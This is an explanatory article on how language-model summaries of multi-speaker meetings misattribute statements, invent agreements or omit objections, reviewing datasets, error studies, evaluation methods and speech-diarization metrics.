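# Misattribution and fabrication in AI summaries of long multi-speaker conversations, and how they are measured

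## What does it mean for a summary to misreport a conversation?

Automatic conversation summarization uses software to turn the record of a meeting, debate or group chat into a short summary. Today the software is usually a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of writing to generate text. People who missed the conversation read the summary instead of the record, and people who were there use it to remember what they decided and who took on which task. Both groups need the right content attached to the right names, and a language model can get either wrong. It can credit a statement to the wrong person, blend two people's positions, report an agreement that nobody reached, or add something that nobody said.

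### Turns, speaker labels and a small meeting

A transcript is the written record of a conversation, divided into turns. A turn is one uninterrupted contribution by one speaker, so a new turn begins when the speaker changes. Pallotta, Ghorbel and colleagues use this rule in *An argumentative annotation schema for meeting discussions*. Each turn carries a speaker label, which may be a name, or only something like "Speaker 4" if software separated the voices in a recording without identifying the speakers.

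*QMSum* (Zhong, Yin and colleagues, 2021) defines a transcript X as a sequence of turns (x₁, …, xₙ), where each turn xᵢ is a pair (uᵢ, sᵢ) of an utterance uᵢ and its speaker sᵢ. A summary is ordinary prose without these pairs, so it preserves who spoke only if the model writes the correct name into the sentence.

The following meeting is constructed. Four colleagues are discussing a software release. In turn 1 Ana says, "I propose we ship on Friday." In turn 2 Ben says, "I object to shipping until a security test passes." In turn 3 Chloe asks, "Dev, could you run it by Thursday?" In turn 4 Dev answers, "I might have time." Then the group moves on to another subject. A faithful summary could read:

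> Ana proposed shipping on Friday. Ben objected to shipping before a security test passes. Chloe asked whether Dev could run the test by Thursday, and Dev said he might have time. The group did not settle on a date.

### What faithfulness asks for

This summary is abstractive, meaning that it rephrases the meeting, whereas an extractive summary copies sentences from the source. People tend to prefer abstractive summaries of conversations, according to *Abstractive Meeting Summarization*, a survey of the field by Rennard, Shang and colleagues (2022). Copied speech includes false starts and repetitions, and is hard to follow for anyone who wasn't at the meeting. But every sentence in an abstractive summary is new text, which may not match the record.

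A summary is faithful to the degree that the transcript supports everything in it. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), an early and influential study of one-sentence news summaries, counts any part of a summary that the source does not support as an error, but exempts paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the source. It divides these errors into intrinsic errors, which distort material in the source, and extrinsic errors, which add material from elsewhere. If Ana proposed shipping on Friday in a meeting with Ben, the summary "Ben proposed shipping on Friday" contains an intrinsic error because it credits her proposal to him. "Ana proposed shipping on Friday to meet a customer's deadline" contains an extrinsic error if nobody mentioned a customer. Later work still uses this distinction, although the models in the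 study are long obsolete.

A statement in a summary can be true without being faithful to the source. Maynez and colleagues accept an addition if it is true and improves the summary, such as the year of an election that the article leaves out. This standard works less well for conversations, because readers often want to know who said or promised what. If Dev never promised to run the test, a summary that says "Dev promised to run the test" misreports the conversation, even if Dev later runs it.

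### Why a conversation is harder than an article

A news article has one narrator, who refers to everyone in the third person and usually puts the facts in a sensible order. Gliwa, Mochol and colleagues (2019) point out in *SAMSum Corpus* that the important facts in a chat are scattered over several people's utterances, that an answer may come a few utterances after its question, and that everyone talks about themselves. A summarizer therefore has to make two changes at once. Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026) describe them in *DIAL-SUMMER* as a shift in structure, from many turns to a few sentences, and a shift in viewpoint, from the first and second person to the third.

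Even a four-turn conversation offers several chances for error. "I" is Ana in turn 1, Ben in turn 2 and Dev in turn 4. "You" in turn 3 is Dev, which we know only because Chloe says his name. "It" in the same turn is the security test, which another speaker mentioned. When a conversation has two speakers, "you" is nearly always the other one. Rennard and colleagues note that with more speakers, it is harder to work out who is speaking to whom and to replace the pronouns with names. Chen and Yang examined 100 sampled conversations for *Multi-View Sequence-to-Sequence Models with Conversational Structure for Abstractive Dialogue Summarization* (2020). The two most frequent difficulties were working out what a referring expression points to (33%) and following speakers as their roles and pronouns change (30%).

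Decisions are even harder, because often no single turn contains them. Rennard and colleagues give an invented example about a remote control. The project manager asks what color the removable cover should be. The industrial designer suggests a few fruit colors, plus black. Two colleagues like the idea, and the manager says, "OK. Let's go with that." The group has clearly decided, but the manager doesn't name the colors, and the designer only suggests them. If the two colleagues had argued for other colors, the manager might have accepted those with the same words.

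A proposal becomes an agreement only when somebody accepts it. *An Empirical Investigation of Proposals in Collaborative Dialogues* applies this rule to 24 typed dialogues in which two people furnish a house from a shared budget. They reach an agreement when one partner accepts the other's suggestion to include a particular item. By that standard, Ana's proposal is still open at the end of the meeting, because Ben rejected it for the time being and set a condition, and Ana neither accepted the condition nor withdrew the proposal. In a longer meeting, she might have changed the date twice or dropped the idea without saying so in any turn.

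Silence makes this worse. Pallotta and colleagues observe that silence can express agreement after a question such as "Do you have something to object?", and that people also agree by applauding and disagree by gesturing. Nobody in the constructed meeting asked such a question, so Chloe's failure to oppose Friday is no evidence that she favors it, and Ana's failure to answer Ben is no evidence that she gave in. If Ana nodded, the written transcript does not show it.

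A summary can also misreport a conversation by changing a verb, so that something possible or planned appears to have happened. *TofuEval* (Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a summary sentence in which a judge "has allowed" thousands of students to graduate, when in the source the ruling only *could* allow it. *CADS* (Kirstein, Wahle and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on summarizing dialogue, includes a more extreme, made-up example in which two people plan a meeting for the next day, and the summary describes it as successfully held the day before, with key decisions made.

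### Five ways to get the meeting wrong

The meeting and the five faulty summaries below are invented. The summaries are fluent, and a reader who had not seen the transcript would have no reason to doubt them.

| Error | Faulty summary | What a reader would wrongly do |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker misattribution | Ben proposed shipping on Friday. Ana objected to shipping until a security test passes. Chloe asked whether Dev could run it by Thursday, and Dev said he might have time. | Take the test result to Ana for approval, and count on Ben's support for Friday |
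| Merged positions | Ana and Ben want to ship on Friday once a security test passes. Dev might have time to run it by Thursday. | Assume that Ana accepts a delay if the test is late, and that Ben is content with Friday if it is not |
| Invented consensus | The group agreed to ship on Friday after a security test, which Dev might have time to run by Thursday. | Announce the Friday date to customers |
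| Fabricated commitment | Ana proposed shipping on Friday. Ben objected to shipping until a security test passes. Dev will run the test by Thursday. | Look for nobody else to run the test, and discover on Thursday evening that it has not happened |
| Omitted objection | Ana proposed shipping on Friday. Chloe asked whether Dev could run a security test by Thursday, and Dev said he might have time. | Treat the test as optional and ship without it |

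Speaker misattribution means crediting a statement, position or commitment to someone who did not make it. Everything in the first faulty summary came up in the meeting, but two names are swapped. Studies define this category differently, which matters when comparing their figures. The "wrong references" category in *What's under the hood* (Kirstein, Wahle and colleagues, 2024) also includes cases where the summary omits the participant's name. The "mis-referencing" category used by Tang and colleagues covers any property or event attached to the wrong thing, and their example is about a fleet of vehicles or vessels rather than a speaker, so a rate of mis-referencing can't be read as a rate of speaker misattribution.

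A summary merges positions when it reports different views as one shared view, and it invents consensus when it reports an agreement or decision that the participants did not reach. These errors look alike and can occur together, but they are distinct because people can share a view without acting on it, and a committee can make a decision that half its members dislike. Invented consensus is also hard to refute because no one in the meeting says "we have not agreed", so a checker has to read the whole discussion to confirm that no one accepted the proposal.

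Fabrication is summary content that nothing in the transcript supports. In the fabricated commitment, replacing "might" with "will" was enough to create a promise with no support in the transcript. Dev, the test and Thursday are all in the transcript, so Maynez and colleagues would call the error intrinsic, meaning that it distorts what is there.

Unlike the others, the last summary contains only faithful sentences. Its problem is omission, which means leaving out a contribution that the reader needed, so checking the sentences in the summary won't reveal it. For this reason, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, measure two kinds of harm separately: whether the summary leaves a speaker out and whether it distorts what the speaker said. Omission is also the hardest of the five to define, since every summary leaves most things out. Ramnath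 and colleagues call it a gray area because what a summary has to include depends on who will use it. For example, someone deciding whether to ship badly needs to know about Ben's objection, but someone drawing up Dev's schedule for the week could do without it.

### Cases on the border

Suppose a summary of the meeting contained the sentence "The product cannot ship until a security test passes." This states Ben's opinion without attributing it to him. A reader would take it for company policy or a technical fact, and might never learn that it is one person's view and could change. Tang and colleagues list stating opinion as fact as an error. Ramnath and colleagues have a wider category, viewpoint distortion, which also covers speakers' accounts of their own actions. If an assistant says it is looking up a recipe, a faithful summary reports that it said so, since the summarizer cannot know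 whether it actually looked. Ramnath and colleagues concede that the category is subjective. The error hardly matters in casual conversation but may matter a great deal in a dispute between a bank and a client.

A summary can also include plausible inferences that the speakers never stated. "Dev is busy this week" fits his answer, but he may dislike running tests. Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad (2024), in *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*, call this circumstantial inference. They give the example of a GPT-4 summary that refers to a child two speakers must pick up from kindergarten as "their son". They consider such guesses reasonable in everyday conversation but much more serious in a medical consultation, where a model might infer diabetes from a discussion of blood sugar.

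Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, use logical implication to classify the sentences of a summary. A sentence is supported if the source implies it. The support is explicit if every event, relation and state in the sentence has an equivalent in the source, and implicit otherwise; "The group did not settle on a date" has only implicit support. A sentence contradicts the source if the source implies its negation. It is "out-dependent" if the source implies it only when combined with outside knowledge. Their example is a golfer who wore the green jacket in the source and won the Masters Tournament in the summary, which looks fully supported to anyone who follows golf. A sentence is fabricated if the source neither contradicts it nor implies it, even with outside knowledge. A sentence is ambiguous if it has two readings that earn different labels. "Chloe asked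 Dev to run the test by Thursday" is arguably ambiguous, since "could you" may be a request or a real question about his time.

Two annotators applied this scheme to 2,044 sentences from summaries by GPT-5 and other models, and on average about 9% of a model's sentences were out-dependent. A study's error rate can therefore change noticeably depending on whether it counts these sentences as errors. The sources were mostly written passages, though, and the annotators had to cite a reliable web page for each out-dependent label. No such page exists for a private meeting. Nothing on the web will confirm that Dev is busy or that Johnny is Greg and Betsy's son, so both guesses count as fabricated under these definitions.

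### The transcripts that researchers use

Most of the research draws on a few collections:

- **AMI** consists of 137 staged meetings in which groups of four play employees of an electronics company designing a remote control.
- **ICSI** consists of 75 real meetings of research groups at the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley, each about an hour long, with six participants on average.
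- **QMSum**, from Zhong and colleagues, combines AMI meetings, ICSI meetings and sessions of Welsh and Canadian parliamentary committees, 232 in all, with 1,808 pairs of a question about a meeting and a summary that answers it.
- **MeetingBank**, which Hu, Ganter and colleagues (2023), in *MeetingBank*, introduced, covers 1,366 council meetings from six US cities, averaging 2.6 hours and 28,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).
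- **SAMSum**, from Gliwa and colleagues, is a set of 16,369 messenger-style chats that linguists made up, each 3 to 30 utterances long and about three quarters of them between two people.
- **The European Parliament debates** of Cunningham and colleagues are 50 debates from 2005 and 2006, with 1,242 speeches.

These datasets differ a good deal in how much they can reveal about who said what. An average AMI meeting runs to 536 turns, so an objection and its answer can be hundreds of turns apart, which cannot happen in a SAMSum chat. But most AMI participants had never met before, and Rennard and colleagues suspect that this made the meetings better behaved than real ones. The human-written summaries also differ. Gliwa and colleagues told SAMSum's annotators to include the speakers' names, while MeetingBank's reference summaries are short descriptions of each item from the council's minutes.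 The reference for one Long Beach discussion of workers' compensation insurance gives the insurer, the premium and the dates but none of the people who spoke, so comparing a model's summary with it could not expose a swapped speaker.

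## How often do current models make these errors?

Published error rates for conversation summaries range from under 2% to 75%, mostly because researchers count different things. Some count summaries that contain at least one error, while others count incorrect sentences, individual facts, or answers to questions about the conversation. Models have also changed greatly since 2021, so the older rates don't describe current models, and the older studies are useful mainly for identifying kinds of error.

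### Short chats and early models

The early studies used short chats, mainly from SAMSum, and tested BART, Pegasus and T5, language models small enough for researchers to retrain on the chats. In *CONFIT*, Tang, Nair and colleagues (2021) marked eight kinds of error in summaries of 100 SAMSum chats and 20 AMI meetings. (This Tang is not the lead author of *TofuEval*.) Their "wrong reference" category covers pronouns that point to the wrong person and names used in place of the correct one, as when Mohit asks Darlene about a test and the summary says Darlene asked Mohit. On the chats, 25% of Pegasus's summaries contained a wrong reference, as did 37% of BART's and 46% of T5's. On the meetings, the rates were 35%, 35% and 50%, but with only 20 meetings, a single summary changes a rate by five percentage points.

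Tang and colleagues then retrained the models, using summaries with swapped nouns as examples of what to avoid and adding a task of predicting whether two words came from the same speaker. Wrong references in the chats fell to between 13% and 18%. In the meetings, BART and Pegasus each improved by a single summary and T5 didn't improve at all, so there is little sign that the gains in chats of about eleven turns extend to meetings with hundreds.

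Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Faithfulness in Dialogue Summarization*, objected that *CONFIT* relied on comparisons with human-written reference summaries, which can be wrong too. They checked 150 SAMSum chats and found factual errors in about 17% of the human summaries. The four models they tested, all versions of BART, made errors in 36% to 50% of their summaries. The two most frequent types were a wrong subject or object, meaning that the wrong person or thing performs or receives an action, and a wrong detail, such as a date or place. In one chat, a grandmother named Winnie, calling herself "Nanna", tells her grandson that she has broken her leg. One model wrote that "Winnie's Nanna" had broken her leg, which turns one speaker into two people.

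*Reference Matters* (Gao, Wan and colleagues, 2023) collected annotations of 4,000 summaries by four models and found errors in 39.65% of those from SAMSum and 43.65% of those from DialogSum, a collection of everyday spoken conversations. The most common errors were wrong entities (people or things) and wrong verbs. *Annotating and Detecting Fine-grained Factual Errors for Dialogue Summarization* (Zhu, Qi and Lau, 2023) counted sentences instead of whole summaries and found errors in 33.3% of sentences about SAMSum chats and 41.9% of sentences about QMSum meetings. The QMSum figure covers only questions whose relevant passages ran to 700 tokens or fewer, so it doesn't show how often the models make errors when the evidence is scattered across a long meeting.

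In all of these studies, errors were common, and getting the person wrong was among the most frequent kinds. An exact rate of speaker misattribution is harder to work out, because "wrong subject or object" and "entity error" also include mistakes about things, and "wrong reference" includes unclear pronouns. The totals also vary with the sample, the version of the model and the annotators. For BART on SAMSum, Wang and colleagues found errors in about 36% of summaries, while Gao and colleagues found them in 26%.

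### From garbled pronouns to plausible guesses

GPT-4 made fewer errors than these models, and its errors were of a different kind. Ferracane and colleagues had GPT-4 and Alpaca-13B, a small open model, summarize SAMSum and DialogSum conversations used in earlier research. Two professional fact-checkers marked every passage that the conversation didn't support. About 23% of GPT-4's summaries contained at least one such passage, whereas earlier work had found errors in fewer than 5% of GPT-3's summaries of news articles.

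A linguist on the team then sorted the errors. About 38% of those from the two language models were circumstantial inferences, or plausible guesses that no speaker stated, compared with 1% of BART's. In one example, Peyton asks Cameron to bring a video game, and Cameron calls Peyton "Honey" and says there isn't time to come home. The summary describes Peyton as Cameron's daughter. Ferracane and colleagues explain such cases with the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that cooperative speakers say as much as the listener needs and no more. Relatives have no reason to tell each other that they are related, so a summarizer has to leave the relationship out or guess it.

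Logical errors, such as reporting that Jane wants to meet later when she asked to move the meeting from 5:00 to 4:30, fell from over half of all errors in the older models to 17% in the newer language models. Errors about who did or said what made up about the same share as before, but the mix of types changed. In BART's summaries, 95% of these errors were pronouns or nouns with a wrong or unclear reference, and 5% were misattributions, which credit something to the wrong source. In the newer models' summaries, 58% were misattributions. In one case, a person asks the other to call or email, but the summary says the other person offered to do so.

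These percentages are shares of errors, so they don't show that GPT-4 misattributed statements more often than BART did. They also combine GPT-4 with Alpaca, which made more of these errors than BART. Still, the change matters because readers can often tell when a pronoun is unclear but have no way to spot a wrong name in a fluent sentence.

### Summarizing topics that nobody discussed

*From Single to Multi* (Belem, Maekawa and colleagues, 2024) tested how well five models, including GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o, could collect what people said about one topic across several conversations, as a meeting assistant might have to do. The researchers gave the models two to ten artificial conversations at a time and asked for bullet points on the topic. Each conversation was about 750 words long and had two to four speakers. The creators of the conversations had written them around known points, so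 Belem and colleagues could use another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to match each bullet against those points. They called a bullet hallucinated if it matched none of the points on the requested topic.

By this measure, the average hallucination rate was between 52% and 75% for conversations, compared with 20% to 45% for news articles. A bullet also counts as hallucinated if it is true but off topic, repeats another bullet, or is too general to match anything, so the 75% doesn't measure fabrication alone. The researchers read more than 700 bullets and attributed most of the errors to these causes. In the news summaries, outright fabrications made up no more than 9% of any model's errors. The rate for conversations also changes by around 30% depending on whether partial matches count as correct, as they do in the published rates. A rarer but more relevant error was overgeneralization, in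 which a model presented one person's opinion as a general claim.

In a second experiment, Belem and colleagues tested for fabrication more directly by asking about topics that fit the general theme but that nobody had discussed. They told the models to reply "No insights found" if there was nothing to report. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote a summary anyway in 79.35% of the conversation cases, and GPT-4o did so in up to 44% of cases. The models did this more often when they received more documents. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, was the most reliable and declined about 71% of the time on news. All of these models are now at least two years old, but the test is still useful because any content in the answer is an error.

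### A search for questions that make assistants fail

The most detailed recent figures come from Microsoft. *Evaluation-as-Search* (Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues, 2026) tested three AI assistants by giving each a transcript and a question about it. From strongest to weakest, the assistants were GPT-5.2-chat, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini. The 20 transcripts came from QMSum and comprised six AMI product-design meetings, six ICSI research meetings and eight parliamentary sessions. The team released the results in August 2026 as a benchmark named MeetingProbe.

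A fixed list of questions may contain few that an assistant finds hard, so Khairy and colleagues built a system that learns from earlier failures what to ask next. It ran for 20 rounds per transcript, with up to ten questions in a round:

1. A planner chooses which mental operations the questions should demand, such as recalling who said something, putting events in order or listing every item. It knows the earlier questions and their scores but never sees the transcript.
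2. A generator, which does see the transcript, turns each choice into a question that a participant might naturally ask.
3. A filter removes questions that the transcript can't answer, that call for speculation, that sound like an exam, or that closely resemble earlier ones.
4. The assistant answers.
5. An evaluator, MARC (Meeting Answer Rating & Calibration), scores the answer from 1 to 5 for faithfulness and for completeness. It sees only the transcript, the question and the answer, so the planner's reasons for expecting a failure cannot sway it.

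An answer counts as a failure if either score is 3 or lower, so an incomplete answer can fail even if it is faithful.

To help the planner, the system keeps a scoreboard that rates each operation d by the formula

UCB(d) = μ_d + c√(ln N / k_d)

Here μ_d is the share of questions using operation d that led to failures, with near misses counted as half a failure, N is the number of questions asked so far, k_d is the number that used operation d, and c is 1. The first term favors operations that have often caused failures, and the second favors those the system has rarely tried. Suppose that after 100 questions, operation A has caused 5 failures in 25 attempts and operation B has caused none in 2. A scores 0.2 + 0.43 = 0.63 and B scores 0 + 1.52 = 1.52, so the formula favors exploring B.

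Khairy and colleagues compared versions of the search on five of the transcripts, running each version three times. The full search produced failures on 7.1% of questions. The rate fell to 2.9% when they replaced the planner's choices with random operations, and to 4.5% when they wrote all 200 questions in advance. It fell only to 6.2% when they removed the scoreboard, a difference that could be due to chance. The gain came mostly from the planner, which recorded what had worked and adjusted its choices.

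### How far to trust the evaluator

MARC is a prompt that gives GPT-5.2 scoring rules and examples. Khairy and colleagues tuned the rules on 150 answers, froze them, and tested MARC on 90 answers to questions about six other meetings. A third were good answers that GPT-5.2 had written with the relevant passages marked, a third were short answers from a much weaker model, and a third were good answers that the researchers had damaged, for example by swapping speakers or inserting false claims. Three Claude Sonnet 4 judges supplied the reference ratings, which the researchers checked against the transcripts.

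MARC's scores had a rank correlation with the reference ratings of 0.66 for faithfulness and 0.73 for completeness, where 1 means both rank the answers in the same order. MARC flagged 81% of the failures, and 85% of the answers it flagged were failures according to the reference ratings.

In another test, GPT-5.2 planted one error in each of 239 good answers, and MARC flagged 219 of them. It caught 93 of 95 speaker swaps but only 44 of 56 changed numbers. The speaker-swap result is encouraging for detecting misattribution, but GPT-5.2 both planted the errors and looked for them, and natural errors may be subtler.

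Khairy and colleagues conclude that the failures MARC flags are trustworthy, but the 85% figure comes from a test designed to include many bad answers. In the search, most of GPT-5.2-chat's answers were good. If MARC wrongly flagged just 2% of those good answers, more than a third of the model's flagged failures would be false alarms. Any failures MARC missed would instead make the measured rate too low. It is hard to tell which effect is larger without human checks on a sample of the flagged answers, so the differences between models are more reliable than the exact rates.

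### What the assistants got wrong

GPT-5.2-chat failed on 5.2% of questions, GPT-4.1 on 10.1% and GPT-4.1-mini on 15.3%. A language model sorted all but one of the 1,049 failures into eight types. The percentages below are shares of failures, not of all questions.

| Failure type | What the assistant does | All three | GPT-5.2-chat | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident paraphrase | Turns vague wording into a definite claim | 27.3% | 29.4% | 24.6% | 28.3% |
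| Unjustified quantification | Invents an exact count or a complete list | 16.9% | 20.3% | 21.5% | 12.6% |
| Speaker misattribution | Credits a statement, proposal or objection to the wrong person | 16.0% | 10.7% | 13.5% | 19.5% |
| Overstated finality | Reports a tentative discussion as a decision | 13.4% | 8.5% | 17.5% | 12.4% |
| Fabricated action items | Invents a task, its owner or its due date | 10.4% | 15.8% | 8.3% | 9.9% |
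| False order of events | Gets wrong who spoke first or when something happened | 8.6% | 8.5% | 8.3% | 8.8% |
| Mischaracterized intent | Gives a speaker the wrong reason for a view | 4.0% | 2.3% | 4.0% | 4.6% |
| Unsupported list of participants | Names or counts people without support | 3.3% | 4.0% | 2.3% | 3.8% |

Multiplying these shares by the failure rates gives the frequency of each error among all questions. Speaker misattribution appeared in about 0.6% of questions for GPT-5.2-chat (5.2% × 10.7%), 1.4% for GPT-4.1 and 3.0% for GPT-4.1-mini. For GPT-5.2-chat, that is only about 19 cases.

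GPT-5.2-chat had half as many failures overall as GPT-4.1, but fabricated action items appeared in about 0.8% of questions for both models. Overstated finality, which is close to invented consensus, fell from about 1.8% with GPT-4.1 to 0.4% with GPT-5.2-chat.

The table has no row for merged positions. Each failure received only one label, so an answer that blended two people's views may be counted as overconfident paraphrase or as another type of error. The largest category also resembles the circumstantial inferences from 2024, since in both cases a model gives a definite meaning to something the speakers left open.

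Khairy and colleagues then put the questions that had caused failures to the other assistants and to two open models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama-3.3-70B. All five models failed on 124 questions, or 11.8% of the 1,047 left after removing duplicates. The researchers attribute these shared failures to difficulties in the transcripts rather than weaknesses of particular models, and recommend the questions as a test for future assistants. They may be right, but MARC graded every answer, so a faulty question or a consistent grading mistake could produce the same pattern. Someone would have to read the 124 questions to tell which are hard and which are faulty or misgraded.

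Failures on the other questions were less consistent across models. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini failed on only 51% and 54% of the questions that the stronger GPT-5.2-chat had failed. A second model could therefore catch some of the first one's errors, though not reliably.

### Why these are not everyday rates

The 0.6% rate does not measure how often an assistant names the wrong speaker in ordinary answers, because the system kept returning to the kinds of question that had already caused failures. Even the version that chose operations at random wrote questions around a specific mental operation, while many people simply ask what they missed.

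There is also no formula for converting the error rate for answering questions into the rate for summaries, which could be higher or lower. An assistant asked "Who objected to shipping on Friday?" has to name someone, while an assistant writing a summary can mention the objection without a name or leave it out. But a summary also makes many claims, any of which could be wrong.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, came closer to everyday use by simply asking 28 models to summarize each of 1,800 conversations. These included 300 meetings from QMSum, MeetingBank and a collection of company earnings calls, averaging about 10,000 tokens and eight speakers. DeepSeek-V3.2 split each summary into single facts and checked them against the transcript. For the meetings, it found support for 98.2% of GPT-5's facts,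 97.3% of GPT-4.1's and 97.2% of GPT-4.1-mini's. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini differed clearly in MeetingProbe but scored almost the same here.

At an error rate of 1.8% per fact, GPT-5 would make roughly one unsupported claim in every two or three meeting summaries if each contained about 22 facts, the average across the whole study. Some of these may be false alarms, because DeepSeek-V3.2's judgments reached a balanced accuracy of 87% against human labels (the average of the share of errors caught and the share of correct facts passed). The score also gives a wrong speaker the same weight as a wrong date. Studies that separate the types of error in summaries tend to cover narrower material. Ramnath and colleagues annotated swapped speakers in summaries of conversations between one person and an AI assistant, and Cunningham and colleagues measured omission and distortion in summaries of European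 Parliament debates.

Models have improved far more at including important facts than at being faithful to the conversation. GPT-4o's meeting summaries covered 36.5% of the facts that Zhou and colleagues had identified as important, and GPT-5's covered 80.7%. Across all conversations, the two models' faithfulness scores were almost the same (96.3% for GPT-4o and 96.4% for GPT-5). Models that reason at length before answering covered more of the important facts than similar models that don't, but they were no more faithful and sometimes less so. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B scored 93.9% for faithfulness, and the ordinary version scored 95.3%.

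Neither Khairy and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues tested a model newer than late 2025, so their rates may not hold for the assistants people use now. If the trend in MeetingProbe continues, newer models probably fail less often overall, but this may not be true of every type of error, given the figures for fabricated action items.

### Why small meetings fail more often than parliaments

In MeetingProbe, all three assistants had their lowest failure rate on the parliamentary sessions, even though a session can have 105 speakers and a meeting only four. The table gives failures per 100 questions, followed by how many of these were severe, defined as a MARC score of 1 or 2 for faithfulness or completeness.

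| Type of meeting | Speakers | GPT-5.2-chat | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product design | 4 | 7.0, severe 1.5 | 14.5, severe 2.6 | 20.2, severe 8.3 |
| Research | 4–8 | 5.8, severe 1.3 | 12.1, severe 1.7 | 18.3, severe 6.2 |
| Parliamentary | 7–105 | 3.4, severe 1.4 | 5.4, severe 1.7 | 9.5, severe 4.0 |

Khairy and colleagues point out that a larger share of the parliamentary failures were severe. For GPT-5.2-chat, the share was 41%, compared with 22% in product design and 23% in research. For GPT-4.1-mini, it was almost the same in parliament (42%) as in product design (41%). The table also shows that severe failures were not more frequent in parliament. For GPT-5.2-chat, they occurred at nearly the same rate in every setting, and their share was higher in parliament mainly because there were fewer mild failures.

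The way people talk is a likely reason. Members of parliament speak formally and in a fixed order, so the record usually makes clear who is speaking and what about. The designers in the AMI meetings interrupt each other, change the subject quickly and say things like "this" or "too great" without explaining what they mean. An assistant that reads too much into such a remark may be only slightly wrong, while one that misreports an explicit statement is more likely to be clearly wrong. Khairy and colleagues did not test this explanation, but Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern in summaries. Of the six kinds of conversation they tested, nearly every model was least faithful on short everyday chats. GPT-5 scored 93.1% on these chats, compared with 98.2% on meetings.

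The comparison is also weak evidence about the effect of the number of speakers, because the parliamentary transcripts have far fewer turns (133 to 393) than the others (407 to 1,831). Among the parliamentary sessions alone, GPT-5.2-chat failed on an average of 4.2% of questions in the four with 71 or more speakers and 2.5% in the four with 11 or fewer. GPT-4.1-mini showed the same tendency (11.6% and 7.4%), but GPT-4.1 showed the reverse (4.6% and 6.2%). With only eight sessions, it is still possible that having more speakers makes errors more likely and that formal procedure more than offsets this.

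## At what stage does a statement get the wrong speaker?

When a meeting exists only as a recording, software has to work out who spoke before a language model can summarize anything. Suppose a microphone in the middle of the table picks up Ben's sentence from the constructed meeting, "I object to shipping until a security test passes." The sentence goes through five steps on its way to the summary, and it can lose its owner at any of them:

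1. Speech recognition turns the sound into words. If Ana is talking at the same moment, the software may write down only her words.
2. Diarization works out which stretches of speech belong to the same voice and labels them "Speaker 1", "Speaker 2" and so on. It may attach Ben's sentence to the end of Ana's turn.
3. Naming matches each label to a person. If "Speaker 2" becomes Dev, then everything Ben said becomes Dev's.
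4. Resolving references means working out what "he" or "that idea" points to. If Chloe later says "I agree with him", the summarizer has to decide whether she means Ben or Dev.
5. Rewriting turns "I object" into "Ben objected". The model may write the wrong name even if the label in the transcript is right.

A language model usually does the last two steps together as it writes. Most of the failure rates in the previous section were measured on clean transcripts, so errors from the audio would add to them.

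### Interruptions and quick replies

*Who Spoke What When?* (Tawara, Cornell and colleagues, 2026) compared several current transcription systems on recordings of office meetings with three to seven speakers. About 90% of the errors were in passages where people talked over each other. Those passages also contained about three quarters of the words, so the error rate per word is a fairer comparison. DiCoW, a chain of specialized programs, had an error rate of 29% in overlapping passages and 8% elsewhere. VibeVoice, a language model trained to transcribe long conversations, had rates of 44% and 14%.

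VibeVoice often transcribed only the dominant voice and left out short interjections. These omissions involve few words but are important, because a "yeah" or "no" spoken over someone else may be the only evidence that a person accepted or rejected a proposal.

Diarization is also error-prone when people reply quickly. *Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback* (He, Guan and colleagues, revised 2026) gives an example from an AMI meeting. One person says "I can explain it", a second says "Yeah", a third asks whether the first has annotated her code nicely, and the first says she has. Google's speech recognizer returned all of this as a single segment, and the system credited it all to the second person, who had said only "Yeah".

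Long recordings cause a further problem if the software processes them in pieces. The model in *A Unified Speech LLM for Diarization and Speech Recognition in Multilingual Conversations* (2025) can tell speakers apart within a piece, but it doesn't process the whole conversation at once and often assigns later turns to the wrong person. Its developers therefore run a separate diarization program on the full recording and give each turn the speaker label that overlaps with it most in time.

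### Two error rates and a worked example

Researchers mainly use two measures for these stages. Diarization error rate (DER) measures time and ignores the words:

DER = (missed speech + false speech + speaker confusion) / total speech time

Missed speech is talk that the software labels as silence, false speech is silence or noise that it labels as talk, and speaker confusion is talk that it assigns to the wrong speaker.

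The other measure, cpWER (concatenated minimum-permutation word error rate), counts words. It joins together everything each speaker said, tries the possible ways of matching the software's speakers to the real ones, and keeps the matching with the fewest errors:

cpWER = (S + D + I) / N

Here S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and N is the number of words people spoke.

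Suppose Ana speaks for three seconds and Ben for five. The software recognizes every word, but notices the change of speaker one second late.

| Speaker | Real words | Words the software credits to them |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | I propose we ship on Friday | I propose we ship on Friday I object |
| Ben | I object to shipping until a security test passes | to shipping until a security test passes |

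The ordinary word error rate, which ignores speakers, is 0%. DER is 1/8, or 12.5%, because one of the eight seconds has the wrong speaker. cpWER counts four errors in 15 words, or 26.7%, because Ana has two extra words and Ben is missing two. It counts a word with the wrong speaker twice, as Cornell, Boeddeker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition*, a review of the CHiME-7 and CHiME-8 transcription competitions. The rate can therefore exceed 100%.

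Both measures can miss serious errors. In a meeting of 5,000 words, moving "I object" from Ben to Ana would add only 0.08 percentage points to cpWER, since every word has the same weight. Both measures also match labels to speakers in whichever way gives the lowest error rate, so if the software labeled all of Ana's speech "Ben" and all of Ben's speech "Ana", both rates could still be 0%.

The two rates can also conflict. The table gives Tawara and colleagues' results for single-microphone recordings, with cpWER first and DER second.

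| System | Interviews, 2 speakers | Office meetings, 3–7 speakers | Dinner parties, 4 speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiCoW | 14.5%, 21.1% | 23.2%, 7.7% | 34.0%, 27.2% |
| VibeVoice | 16.0%, 9.9% | 35.8%, 18.5% | 68.8%, 35.8% |
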